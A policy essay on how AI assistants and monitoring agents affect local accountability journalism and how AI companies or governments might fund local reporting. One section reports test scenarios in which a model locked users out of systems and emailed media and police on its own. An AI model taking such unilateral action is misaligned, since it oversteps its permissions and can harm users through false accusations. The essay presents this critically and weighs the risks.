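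How much it matters that people learn the facts privately depends on what officials fear. In Prat and Strömberg's model, it makes no difference how voters learn the facts, so 500 people informed in private count for as much as 500 newspaper readers. That is reasonable for elections, because people vote alone, but less so for protests, recall campaigns and crowded council meetings, which require people to know that others will join in. Bell's top administrators, for example, resigned long before anyone could vote on the matter.

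AI would also have difficulty dealing with sources. A city employee with evidence of fraud needs to trust whoever receives it. Most American states give reporters some legal protection for confidential sources, but a court can order an AI company to hand over a chat log. A reporter can also meet the employee, judge whether the story makes sense and ask who else might confirm it.

An assistant has no human sources, so it depends on records that officials largely control. Liu and colleagues found that members of the public get a median of 10% of the speaking time at council meetings, so a transcript is mostly the government's account of its own work.

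### Agents that monitor and publish

Some companies provide local coverage without residents having to ask for it. Locunity, a startup in the San Francisco Bay Area, monitors councils, planning commissions and school boards and turns their meetings into newsletter-style briefings. Its founder, Jonathan Bash, wants to bring civic reporting back to news deserts, according to News Machines. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) lists Locunity and CitizenPortal as companies already using AI agents to produce news articles at scale. In Maine, two friends who couldn't keep up with their town's meetings started a similar service called Civic Sunlight, which CJR's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025) describes as surprisingly well received.

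These services address two of the objections. They publish without waiting for a question, and if enough residents subscribe, everyone in town can see the same report. Officials who know that every meeting will produce a public summary may be more careful, but they may also say less in public. Although Digital Democracy can count the votes that California's legislators avoid casting, no software can transcribe a private conversation that nobody recorded.

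Earlier websites that repackaged other people's reporting had no detectable effect on corruption cases. AI monitoring agents might do better because they work directly from meetings and can cover something no journalist has noticed. But a briefing on what officials said resembles a readable set of minutes, and it becomes accountability reporting only when someone checks whether the officials were telling the truth.

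Errors also add up. Connecticut has 169 municipalities, so an agent that covered one meeting a month in each would publish 2,028 reports a year. If only 1% of them contained a serious mistake, there would be about 20 such reports a year. An automated service needs someone to take residents' complaints, as a newspaper editor does, and that raises its cost.

Anyone can run one of these agents, including groups with a political agenda. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Locally created AI tool transcribes and dissects government meetings* (2025) describes a local think tank that uses AI to follow public meetings. Such monitoring adds scrutiny where there may be none, but whoever writes the instructions decides what counts as suspicious. A group that wants lower taxes might have its agent flag every new job at city hall but overlook a badly run pension fund.

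Paying residents to attend government meetings is a cheaper way to keep people in the room. City Bureau, a newsroom in Chicago, runs a program called Documenters that pays residents to take notes at these meetings and uses the notes as a basis for local news. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Participatory Journalism and Its Potential in AI-Assisted Local News* argues that newsrooms should combine AI tools with programs like Documenters. A note-taker can record details that a transcript would miss, such as who left early or who was whispering to a developer.

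### Bell as a test

The table shows how a 2026 system might have handled each step of the Bell case. These are judgments based on the tools above, since nobody has tested a system on the case.

| Step | Could a 2026 system have done it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Question a special election with one item on the ballot | Probably | The ballot text did not mention pay |
| Notice four boards that met for one minute each | Yes, from recordings or timed minutes | The city would have had to post them |
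| Obtain the contracts | It could have drafted the request | The city could delay or refuse |
| Compare Rizzo's pay with other cities' | Yes, in seconds | It needed his pay first |
| Discover that the council never approved the police chief's contract | Possibly, by comparing the contract with the minutes | Rizzo and Spaccia kept the contract secret |
| Get officials to explain themselves | Only in writing | Officials could ignore the questions |
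| Publish | Yes | Residents would have had to see it and believe it |

A monitoring agent might well have flagged the one-minute meetings in 2005 or 2006, years before the Los Angeles Times raised the alarm. But that alert would not have revealed anyone's salary. Somebody would have had to take it seriously, demand the contracts and keep pushing until they arrived. A determined resident could have done this with an assistant, but could also have written the letter demanding the contracts without one.

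Since a change in disclosure rules, California's state controller has published local officials' pay online, so an assistant could now find a salary like Rizzo's without a records request. The public database probably helps more here than the AI does, though AI could compare every city's figures each year without anyone asking.

Prosecutors could have used evidence from an AI system as easily as evidence from a newspaper. But the administrators' pay appeared to be legal, and they left under public pressure, which private answers from an AI could not easily have created. Residents could have shared an AI report as they did the newspaper's story, but the council could have dismissed a chatbot's answer on someone's phone more easily than a story two reporters had checked.

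### Should an assistant report wrongdoing itself?

An AI agent working inside city hall might come across fraud, for example while reconciling accounts for a finance director who is stealing. It would then have evidence that no outside reporter could get.

In tests, some models have acted on evidence of wrongdoing. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described scenarios in which the model found serious wrongdoing by its users, had command-line access and was told to take initiative. The model often took drastic action, such as locking users out of their systems or emailing the media and law enforcement. These scenarios were artificial and the instructions were unusually bold, so the results don't show how the model behaved in ordinary use.

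Anthropic has since told Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, at least for now. Its reasons are that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude can still raise its concerns with the people it works for or refuse to continue.

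There is reason for some caution about letting AI agents report fraud, because even a low error rate can make most of their reports false. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks for local governments and 100 of those tasks involve fraud. If the agents catch 90 of those cases and wrongly report one in every 1,000 innocent tasks, they would make about 1,000 false accusations, and more than nine in ten of their reports would be wrong. An agent also has only some of the relevant information, and someone could plant false evidence to get a rival investigated.

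But complete silence can also do harm, especially in a town where nobody else is watching. A city could authorize its AI agents in advance to send concerns to an independent auditor or inspector general, who would investigate before anyone made a public accusation. This would catch less wrongdoing if the auditor were part of the scheme, but it would still avoid leaving the decision to the finance director.

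### Watching the AI company

An AI company that acts as a local watchdog may have business before the officials it covers. Data centers need land, power and water, and their developers often ask local governments for permits and tax breaks. DuPont's hold over the press in Parkersburg shows the risk of local media depending on a company they should cover.

The Axios arrangement raises a milder version of this concern. According to CJR, Axios reporters in cities where OpenAI helped pay for newsletters have covered fights over data centers, and Axios has continued to report damaging allegations against OpenAI. But Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, says the deal is "silent" on editorial independence, and most Axios stories about OpenAI don't mention the deal. VandeHei argues that readers can judge for themselves whether the coverage is biased, but they can do so only if they know about the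 funding.

Bias would be harder to find in an assistant's private answers than in a newsletter. An assistant could, for example, play down the water use of a data center its own developer wanted to build. Rival assistants offer a partial check, although their developers all need data centers too. Reporters or researchers could ask several assistants the same questions and publish the answers, but only if someone had already noticed the project.

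## Should AI companies pay for local reporting?

Local reporting benefits people who never read it, so there is a good case for someone other than readers to help pay. It is less likely that AI companies will pay out of self-interest, because each can use facts from reporting that a competitor helped fund. As of December 2026, neither Canada's law on payments for news nor Australia's covers AI assistants, and the known sums that AI companies give local newsrooms are small.

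### Waldman's proposal

Steven Waldman of Rebuild Local News argues that AI companies should fund local reporting because their products depend on it. He writes that better answers to local questions would make users more loyal, and that companies would spend less on filtering out false information and fighting lawsuits. He thinks a few billion dollars a year would revive community news.

Some of it could come from OpenAI's nonprofit arm, which in October 2025 expected to hold about $100 billion of stock in the for-profit company. A tenth of that would create a $10 billion endowment. At a payout of 4.5%, newsrooms would receive

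$10 billion × 0.045 = $450 million a year

Waldman would prefer to spend the money on subsidizing each local reporter a newsroom keeps or hires. At $60,000 each, $450 million would pay for 7,500 new reporters, adding more than a quarter to the country's roughly 26,500 local journalists. But if the subsidy also covered journalists already employed, it would come to about $17,000 each. Many of those journalists would have kept their jobs anyway, so the number of extra reporters would be far below 7,500.

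An endowment would protect newsrooms if a company lost interest in supporting them. But the endowment would need to sell its OpenAI stock and invest elsewhere, or reporters' pay would still depend on how well OpenAI was doing.

### Would self-interest be enough?

Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, presented the company's local news partnerships as part of its mission rather than a commercial necessity, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. That fits the low demand for local news among ChatGPT users.

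Even if local reporting were worth more to AI companies than it costs, they might not pay for it. Suppose a council reporter costs $60,000 a year and improves the answers of five AI companies, which is worth $20,000 a year to each. Together they gain $100,000, but a company that paid the full cost itself would lose $40,000. Each would rather wait for another to pay, because all five can use the facts once the newspaper publishes them.

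This free-riding is less of a problem for the endowment, because a nonprofit doesn't need to earn back what it gives. But the endowment would then have to compete with every other charitable use of $10 billion, such as medical research, and the commercial value of local news to AI companies wouldn't strengthen its case.

A newsroom that sues an AI company pays for a case that could help all the others, so accepting a deal with the company is often more attractive. Matt Pearce, the policy director of Rebuild Local News, told the Columbia Journalism Review that such a partnership "benefits you but no one else."

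### AI companies or taxpayers?

A newsroom that needs an AI company's money may hesitate to investigate that company, and the terms of their deal can be secret. Neither Axios nor OpenAI would tell the Columbia Journalism Review whether their contract prevents Axios from suing.

The main argument for using taxes is that watchdog reporting is close to what economists call a public good. One person's use of it leaves no less for others, and people who don't pay still benefit. If a newspaper keeps a town's interest payments down, every taxpayer saves money, including those who have never bought a copy. General taxation spreads the cost of the reporting across all of them.

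AI companies could reasonably be asked to pay more than other taxpayers because they profit from reporting and may reduce the income that supports it. But newspapers lost most of their jobs before AI summaries existed, so a charge based on the harm AI has done would cover only a small part of the cost of rebuilding local news.

Public money also creates dependence. The *White Paper* from TCIS, a Canadian internet policy group, argues that news media should not come to see government as a permanent source of funding, and that public support should go to companies developing new business models. Dependence is less dangerous when a national government funds local papers, because the councils and school boards those papers cover don't control the money. Setting the amounts by a fixed formula also gives officials less chance to reward friendly coverage.

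### Six ways to pay

| Route | How it works | Who gets paid | Effect on accountability reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private licensing | An AI company buys the right to use articles | Publishers it chooses | None unless the contract requires it |
| Copyright claims | A publisher sues over copying | Owners of the copied text | None; owners can spend the money as they like |
| Statutory licensing | A law allows the copying and sets a fee | Depends on how the law divides the fees | Weak if payment follows readership |
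| Bargaining code | A law makes platforms negotiate with publishers | Publishers able to bargain, alone or as a group | Depends on how they share the money |
| Levy | The government taxes platforms | Newsrooms that meet set criteria | Can favor places with little coverage |
| Subsidy per reporter | The government or a fund pays part of a salary | Employers of local reporters | Fairly direct, though it can also pay for sports coverage |

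How the money is divided matters more for oversight than where it comes from. Suppose a $100 million fund paid outlets each time an AI assistant used their stories. If local stories made up one in every 200 uses, local outlets would get $500,000, enough to pay about eight reporters nationwide. They would get far more if the fund were divided according to how many reporters each outlet employs, because a council story takes a lot of work and has few readers.

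### OpenAI's local deals

By January 2025, OpenAI had arrangements with 19 news publishers and organizations, including the Associated Press and Le Monde, according to Nieman Lab. Meta's AI licenses cover Reuters, News Corp, Fox News, Newsmax and Le Monde, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026). One contract with a large publisher gives an AI company a huge archive, while a small weekly's stories may be worth less than the legal work needed to license them.

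No AI company appears to have disclosed how much of its licensing money goes to local outlets. Apart from licensing, OpenAI gave $5 million plus $5 million in technology credits in 2023 to the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local newsrooms. In July 2026 it renewed the arrangement with $5 million plus $3 million in credits over two years.

The first round gave grants to 31 newsrooms. The entire $5 million would have averaged about $161,000 per newsroom, but the partnership also helped launch a studio for AI products. Newsrooms used the support to build tools for fundraising, translation, data analysis and similar work, so its effect on accountability reporting is indirect. The new cash comes to $2.5 million a year, just over 0.5% of what Waldman's endowment would pay.

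OpenAI's deal with Axios pays for reporting more directly. Under a three-year agreement, OpenAI covers the startup costs of 13 local newsletters, four announced in January 2025 and nine in 2026. In return, it can train its models on Axios's free stories, and ChatGPT can quote and summarize them with links. The companies have not disclosed the price. Axios's local newsrooms have one to four journalists each, so 13 would employ at most 52. The actual number is probably much lower, since Robert Sanchez writes two of the newsletters alone.

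The newsletters cover elections and council votes as well as restaurants, so some of the money pays for accountability reporting. But most of it goes to places that already have reporters. Of the first cities Axios chose, only Huntsville, Alabama, which has no daily newspaper, comes close to being a news desert. Axios's Jim VandeHei told CJR that serving communities with no coverage would be "the Holy Grail," but the company first has to make the business work in established markets.

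It isn't clear whether the newsletters can outlast the deal. In January 2025 VandeHei told Nieman Lab that a local newsroom takes about three years to reach or approach profitability. In August 2026 he told CJR that it would be "a great success" if each city made a profit within five years. Axios says it plans to keep the first four newsrooms open if OpenAI stops paying.

### What copyright protects

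American courts have not settled whether AI companies need permission to train on news. Two California judges ruled in June 2025 that training AI models on books was fair use, which allows some copying without permission, but one of them said such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

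Even a clear win for publishers would do little to protect watchdog reporting, because copyright covers the wording of a story and not the facts in it. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court ruled that a telephone company did not own the names and numbers in its directory, however much work it had put into collecting them. Likewise, the Los Angeles Times could stop someone from copying its article about Bell, but anyone could repeat the most valuable fact in it, that Robert Rizzo earned $787,637.

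The Supreme Court made a narrow exception in 1918, when it let the Associated Press stop a rival from taking its fresh war news. Later courts have applied this "hot news" rule sparingly.

Publishers can still object when an AI company copies their articles for training, or when its assistant copies one while looking up an answer. That gives them some power to demand payment, but less when another outlet has rewritten the story, because the assistant can get the facts there. Copyright is therefore likely to reward large archives and distinctive writing more than a short report of a council vote.

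Successful lawsuits wouldn't necessarily pay for reporters, either. Eight of the newspapers suing OpenAI belong to Alden Global Capital, an investment firm, which could spend any damages outside its newsrooms. Small papers face another obstacle in the United States, where publishers can usually claim the most generous damages only if they registered their work promptly.

Under a statutory license, small papers would receive a set fee when AI companies copy their articles, without having to sue, much as songwriters receive a set royalty when someone records their song. But publishers would lose the right to refuse permission, and they still wouldn't own the facts they report.

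### Canada's Online News Act

Canada and Australia began making platforms pay for news before AI assistants were common. Canada's Online News Act, modeled on a 2021 Australian code, became law in June 2023. It requires the largest platforms to bargain with publishers. If they can't agree, an arbitrator chooses one side's final offer.

Google avoided that process by agreeing to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, for five years. In return, it received a five-year exemption, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. A nonprofit, the Canadian Journalism Collective, divides the money based on how many full-time staff each outlet has producing original news.

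*Audit Reveals $60M in Google News Funds Paid Before Checks Were Done* (Quintet, 2026) reports that 445 news businesses shared C$96.7 million from the fund's first year. Newspapers and other publishers got C$60.7 million, and caps limited broadcasters to 30% of the fund and the CBC to 7%. The average was about C$217,000 per business, but small outlets get much less. One family-owned publisher in Alberta receives about C$28,000 a year and called it a "gamechanger," according to Digital Content Next (2026), a publishers' trade group that supports the law.

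Legree (2026) found in *News outlets received $60M under Online News Act* that the largest payments in 2026 went to Postmedia (C$10.3 million), Bell Media (C$8.6 million), Corus (C$7 million) and The Globe and Mail (C$4.1 million). Those four received 29% of the year's C$102.5 million. Some of this money supports local reporting, because Postmedia owns many regional papers. But the formula counts a sports reporter the same as a council reporter, and it doesn't show whether any outlet hired more of either.

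The collective paid 60% of the first year's money before it had checked the hours each newsroom claimed. Some outlets had overstated their staff or counted freelancers, who didn't qualify. A board member told Legree that the money the collective failed to recover came to less than 0.1% of payments.

Canada's Online News Act does not cover AI assistants. Google Search is the only service that has declared itself subject to the law, according to the *Status Report on the Implementation of the Online News Act 2024-2025* from the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting regulator. Google's AI Overviews appear within that service, but Google pays the same fixed sum however many of its answers use AI. Bridgman and Owen point out that the law was designed for platforms that link to news, while AI models write their own answers from it.

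A parliamentary committee has recommended that the government consider updating the Act for AI. Cardozo and Law go further in a report described by World Press Freedom Canada and propose adding AI companies' chat products to the services that must bargain.

### When Meta withdrew news

Meta chose to stop carrying news in Canada instead of paying for it. On August 9, 2023, it finished blocking news on Facebook and Instagram for Canadian users. Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) compared outlets' social media activity in June 2023 with the same period a year later:

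- Likes, comments and shares on Facebook and Instagram fell by 85%.
- Engagement across all five platforms studied fell by 43%, because gains elsewhere made up for little of the loss.
- Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 stopped posting on any platform.

Only three of the other 57 outlets went silent, which suggests that the block hurt local news most. Many local outlets had no account on any other platform. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch*, a 2025 paper on the same project, found a similar pattern on Facebook alone, where engagement fell by about 64% for national outlets and 85% for local ones.

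These numbers measure lost exposure. An outlet that stops posting on Facebook may still cover every council meeting, and the study did not track website visits, revenue or jobs. Some outlets might also have stopped posting for other reasons. But there is little sign that Canadians found the missing news elsewhere. Only 22% knew about the block a year later, and people shared screenshots of articles to get around it. Lavigne, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *The News Canadians Actually See* that local outlets in rural areas and small towns had largely disappeared from social media.

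Google's payments may not have made up for this. *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (Geist, 2026) reports that some recipients said in the first annual audit of the Act that they "made more money before the removal of news" from some social media platforms. Others clearly gained, and nobody appears to have calculated the net effect on local reporting.

AI companies could respond to a similar law by blocking news, as Facebook did. Local news is such a small part of what people ask ChatGPT about that OpenAI could probably drop it without losing many users. Blocking news completely would be harder for an assistant than it was for Facebook, though, because the same facts also appear on blogs, forums and government websites. A badly designed law might therefore leave residents with answers that draw on a city's press releases but not on the work of reporters who question them.

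Meta was still blocking news in Canada in November 2026. MediaPolicy.ca described a rumored agreement under which Meta would bring news back, pay nothing under the Online News Act, and seek AI licenses with publishers of its choice. The rumor rests on an anonymous source, and the head of a Canadian publishers' group doubts it. On December 2, *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter from the media union Unifor to the responsible minister, objected to the reported exemption. If the deal went through, large publishers would probably get the AI money, while small papers would regain only their free distribution.

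### Australia's levy

Australia's parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive on August 20, 2026. The law imposes a 2.5% levy on the Australian advertising revenue of companies that have a significant search or social media service and earn more than A$250 million from local advertising. The levy applies whether or not a platform carries news, so Meta can't avoid it by removing news. The companies covered are Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*).

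A platform can reduce its levy to zero by making deals with at least eight Australian news businesses. Each dollar paid to a large publisher cancels A$1.50 of the levy, and each dollar paid to a small or medium-sized one cancels A$2. No single deal can cancel more than a quarter of the total.

A platform with A$1 billion in Australian advertising revenue would owe a levy of A$25 million. It could cancel the levy with A$16.7 million in deals with large publishers or A$12.5 million in deals with smaller ones. Newsrooms would get less from these deals than if the platform paid the levy and the government passed all of it on to them. Platforms have a reason to approach small publishers, because each dollar spent on those deals cancels more of the levy. But a platform needs only eight deals, so most local papers may never get an offer.

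If platforms do pay the levy, a companion law distributes the money to newsrooms. AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026) reports that the formula adds 20% for journalists based in regional areas and for small and medium-sized publishers. The law also provides grants for outlets with annual revenue below A$150,000. Park and Fisher (2026) still argue in *Australian laws to make tech companies pay for news will help* that the scheme favors large outlets and leaves small independent ones with little support. The law is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on newsrooms.

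The Australian law does not cover AI platforms (AdNews, *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'*, 2026). Google and Meta develop AI, but they owe the levy because of their search and social media businesses. Simply extending the levy to AI assistants might raise little money, because a company that earns most of its income from subscriptions would owe little under a tax on advertising.

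The United States could also resist extending these laws to AI. *The News Bargaining Incentive is put on ice* (Gray, 2026) reports that the White House called an early draft of the Australian law "foreign extortion." Meta expects trade talks between Canada and the United States to settle its dispute in Canada.

### Paying for reporters directly

A subsidy paid per reporter avoids having to decide which story an AI answer used or what that story was worth. Illinois has tried a tax credit for employing local journalists, and the US House of Representatives passed a national version that never became law. The money could come from general taxes, a levy on AI companies or an endowment like Waldman's.

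Canada already spends heavily on this approach. Its 2026 budget includes about half a billion Canadian dollars in tax credits for journalists' wages, Geist reports, and extends them to broadcasters such as Bell and Rogers. It also permanently doubles funding for the Local Journalism Initiative, which pays for civic reporting in underserved communities. A C$595 million package in 2019 did not stop layoffs and closures, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canada's News Bargaining Code* (2025), but it is unclear how many more there would have been without it.

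Wage subsidies mostly pay for journalists who already have jobs. If a credit of $20,000 per reporter leads a paper with ten reporters to hire one more, the subsidy costs $220,000 for one extra reporter. The cost per extra reporter is lower if some of the original ten would otherwise have lost their jobs, which is quite likely in an industry that has been shrinking by about 7% a year. Paying only for new positions would be cheaper, but papers could lay people off and rehire them to qualify.

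Lawmakers could limit the subsidy to reporters who cover councils, courts and schools, but whoever checked what each reporter covers would gain some influence over the news. More simply, they could pay a higher rate in counties with one news source or none. That would still support some sports coverage, but it would put reporters where councils are most likely to have nobody watching them.

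## What duties are proposed for how assistants handle local news?

Since December 3, 2026, publishers have had a legal right to keep their work out of the AI answers Google shows in Britain without losing their place in its ordinary search results. Google must also credit the sources its AI search features use there. No other country appears to have rules this specific on how AI intermediaries treat news, and the British rules don't apply to ChatGPT or Claude. Most of the other duties that researchers and publishers want are still proposals. They would mainly help existing reports reach people, and few would lead to new reporting.

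### Who wants what

In 2025 the EBU and the World Association of News Publishers issued *News Integrity in the Age of AI*, a set of five principles for AI companies. Under these principles, companies should use news only with permission, fairly recognize its value, make the original source apparent and accessible, draw on a range of outlets, and work with newsrooms on standards. After its audit that October, the EBU also called for ongoing independent monitoring of assistants.

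IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) recommends standardized "nutrition labels" that show where an AI answer came from, along with collective licensing and a publicly funded AI news service led by the BBC. Bridgman and Owen followed their Canadian audit with a March 2026 policy memo, which suggests that assistants should name their journalistic sources by default.

The British rules come from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to write rules specifically for Google. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to the CMA's *SMS Decision Notice* (2025).

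The last two columns of the table are judgments, because nobody has yet measured what any of these duties does for local news.

| Duty | Main supporters | Law on December 5, 2026 | Exposure loss | Production loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and link to sources | Bridgman and Owen, EBU | Binding on Google's AI search features in the UK, though Google need not name the outlet in the text | Slightly lower | Very slightly lower |
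| Let publishers refuse AI summaries | British publishers | Binding on Google in the UK | Possibly higher | Slightly lower if it leads to payment |
| Give researchers usage data | EU lawmakers | Binding in the EU on the largest platforms and search engines | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Audit accuracy independently | EBU | No duty to audit whether answers are right | Lower if companies fix the errors | No effect |
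| Tell users when no local reporting turned up | None of the three groups above | No duty | No direct effect, but users get a warning | No direct effect |
| Give local or public-service outlets prominence | Public broadcasters | No duty for AI answers | Lower where an outlet exists | Slightly lower |

### Naming the newspaper

Bridgman and Owen propose that assistants identify their sources in the answer, whether or not the user asks. An answer about a school board vote would name the weekly newspaper that reported it and link to the story. They call this perhaps the most tractable question their audit raised, because it doesn't depend on settling copyright or payment first. They accept that a rule would have to define what counts as a source.

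The effect of a duty to credit sources depends on how it defines "source." In one audit, Claude credited Toronto Life for facts that the Toronto Star had paid to report. This would have been acceptable if the duty were only to name the page the assistant used. A duty to name whoever did the original reporting would be fairer to the Star, but the assistant would have to trace each fact back through rewrites that may omit where it came from.

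Britain's attribution rule gives Google a lot of discretion. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of June 3 requires Google to take "reasonable steps" to attribute content clearly and accurately and give users a clear way to reach it. Google may balance this against design, user experience and the diversity of sources. A small link beside a paragraph could therefore be enough, even if the text never names the newspaper. The rule applies only to search, not to Google's Gemini assistant.

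The CMA first proposed crediting any content that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. It dropped the phrase after Google objected that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources, according to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). The CMA also declined to require a complaints process for publishers whose work Google misattributes, because Google's index covers several billion websites. A weekly newspaper whose story is garbled can use the thumbs-down button available to all users or withdraw the story from AI answers.

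Naming a newspaper in an answer would earn the paper little money. If an assistant used a weekly's stories in 10,000 answers a month, and one in every 5,000 people who saw the paper's name bought a $100 subscription, the paper would gain 24 subscribers a year, worth $2,400, or 4% of a reporter's salary. This estimate is probably high, because one in 5,000 was the rate assumed for people who had visited a paper's website.

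The better argument for naming sources is that it helps residents oversee the council. A complaint based on "the AI told me" is easy to dismiss, but if the resident can name the article, the council and other residents can check it.

### Refusing AI summaries

Publishers could already refuse some uses of their work in AI training. But they couldn't stay out of AI Overviews without giving up the preview text that helps persuade people to click their ordinary search links.

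Google must now let publishers withhold content from both training and "grounding", which means retrieving a page to write an answer from it, in Gemini as well as search. For AI search features, publishers can already withhold a whole section of a website from grounding, and from March 3, 2027 they will be able to withhold a single page. Google may not get around a refusal by acquiring the same content elsewhere, or punish a publisher by ranking its links lower in ordinary search results.

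These rights depend on where the reader is. A weekly in southern Illinois has a legal right to keep its stories out of answers that Google shows in London, but British law doesn't cover answers shown in Illinois. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google plans to offer the controls worldwide, but Google could presumably change them outside Britain without breaking this rule.

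Opting out may not bring back many readers. People clicked on more ordinary results in Agarwal and Sen's experiment because the whole Overview was gone, but a newspaper that opts out removes only its own work. Google can still write an Overview from other sources. Ordinary results may then get no more clicks than before, and the paper loses any clicks it was getting from links inside the Overview. According to the CMA's *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary*, a participant at one of the CMA's meetings made a similar point, that Google could replace the publisher with a competitor.

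A county's only newspaper has more bargaining power than one of five papers covering the same story because it is harder to replace. But if it refuses, the Overview may rely on the council's press release instead. The paper would then protect its business, but residents who read only the summary would miss its reporting. This is the only duty in the table that could easily increase exposure loss.

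Some publishers have been cautious about opting out of Google's AI search features. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*, reported in November that the Daily Mail and the review site Trusted Reviews were waiting for click figures that Google had to provide by December 3. The opt-out also covers AI Overviews and AI Mode together, so a publisher can't leave just one. Google has meanwhile started to show Top Stories, its selection of news links, inside AI Overviews, according to Southern (2026), in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. Opting out would hurt publishers more if it meant losing a place among those links.

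Many publishers wanted a stronger remedy, in which Google would use separate programs, called crawlers, to collect web pages for search and for AI. A publisher could then block the AI crawler instead of trusting Google to respect a setting. Google argued that separate crawlers would be expensive and bring no tangible benefit to consumers, and the CMA chose the settings instead.

The CMA expects that having the right to refuse will help publishers negotiate payment from Google. It planned to wait 12 months after imposing the rule before deciding whether to go further. A national newspaper group with lawyers can use that bargaining power sooner than a weekly with three employees.

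### Usage data

Google must give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their work in AI search features. The CMA's guidance calls for figures on how often the features showed a publisher's content, how many clicks it received and the click rate, all reported separately from those for ordinary search. Google must also mark visits that come from AI features, so that a newspaper can test Google's claim that AI sends better readers by checking whether those visitors read more or subscribe more often.

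Many publishers asked for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google replied that people move between the two and that separate figures would be volatile, and the CMA did not require them. The figures also can't show how many people would have visited if there had been no AI answer, which is what a newspaper most needs to know.

These figures go to publishers. The EU's Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study societal risks, including risks to media pluralism. A researcher could ask how often answers about local councils cite a newspaper and how often they cite only the council. Data from small places would need some protection, because a handful of questions from one rural county might identify the people who asked them.

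### Accuracy audits

The CMA considered asking Google for figures on how often its AI answers are accurate, but dropped the idea. It reasoned that publishing error rates for Google alone could put it at a disadvantage, since nobody could compare them with its rivals' rates, and it had no evidence that Google was less accurate than similar services. That is a good argument for testing every assistant the same way, but the CMA's powers here apply only to Google. Google must still explain how it ensures and measures factual accuracy.

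Several publishers also wanted an independent audit at the start of whether Google was following the rules. The CMA will instead rely on Google's own reports, due every six months in the first year and usually once a year after that, and can commission outside experts if it has concerns. The CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* requires Google to hand over the methods and results of any audits it carries out. The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest services, but the auditors check whether a company met its legal duties, so an assistant that gets a town's tax rate wrong could still pass.

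An audit of local answers would be affordable. To measure an error rate of about 20% to within five percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence level, an auditor needs

1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² = 246 questions

Testing four assistants on counties with several news sources, one source and none would take 738 questions put to each assistant, or 2,952 answers, about as many as in the EBU's study. At 15 minutes an answer, one person would need about four and a half months to check them. It would be harder to write fair questions about places where no journalist has established the facts.

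Companies would probably fix some of the errors an audit found. Those fixes would help residents learn what local reporters had already published, but an audit can't supply facts that nobody has reported or recorded.

### Saying when nobody reported it

An assistant could tell users when it found no local reporting. None of the three groups of proposals includes this duty, but it could be added naturally to IPPR's labels. The labels would explain how a tool selected its sources and give users more choice over them, according to the trade magazine Press Gazette. In IPPR's test of 100 British news queries, government websites made up 23% of the sources and news outlets 40%. A label on an answer about a school closure might show that the school district published all three of its sources.

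To comply, an assistant would add a sentence such as "I found no independent reporting on this vote, so this answer relies on the board's minutes." The wording matters because a failed search doesn't prove that no report exists. Suppose people ask about 100 council votes, a local paper covered 80 of them, and the assistant's search misses the article 30% of the time. The assistant would show the notice for 44 votes, 24 of which the paper had covered. If it instead claimed that no reporting existed, it would be wrong more than half the time, and it would wrongly tell residents that their newspaper hadn't done its job.

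A newspaper that has opted out of AI answers would suffer most from this. The assistant could at least add that some local outlets don't let it use their work.

The notice would warn residents that they are reading the government's own account. Although someone would still have to pay for reporters, the notice might also help somewhat in producing local news, because a count of the questions that triggered it could show funders and startups where people want local news and can't get it.

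### Prominence for local outlets

Britain's Media Act 2024 requires smart TVs and streaming devices to make public broadcasters easy to find. An EU directive lets member states adopt similar rules for audiovisual services. Neither law covers AI answers, according to the think tank Interface's *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), although a review of the directive could extend it to them. Such a duty might require an assistant to cite a qualifying local outlet first whenever that outlet had a relevant report.

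Supporters of a prominence rule can point out that AI companies already decide which outlets people see. In IPPR's test, the most cited outlet received 34% of all citations of news sources. An assistant that picks the sources that are easiest to retrieve will tend to favor large, free national sites and official pages, and a small weekly can do little about it. The rule would at least make the choice public and open to challenge.

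The main objection is that somebody has to decide which outlets qualify. Under Viktor Orbán, Hungary's public broadcaster closely followed the government's line, so a rule favoring public broadcasters would have spread propaganda. Including and labeling public-service media therefore can't "guarantee" trustworthy results, as Interface argues it does. The risk is especially serious for watchdog reporting, because officials may most want to exclude the outlets that are investigating them.

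Simple criteria would also misclassify some outlets. A rule based on location would let in "pink slime" sites, and a rule based on age or circulation would exclude startups while protecting ghost newspapers. Regular coverage of public meetings would be a better test, since anyone can check it and it doesn't depend on an outlet's opinions. An independent body could apply the test and hear appeals. The rule would still not help a county without an outlet.

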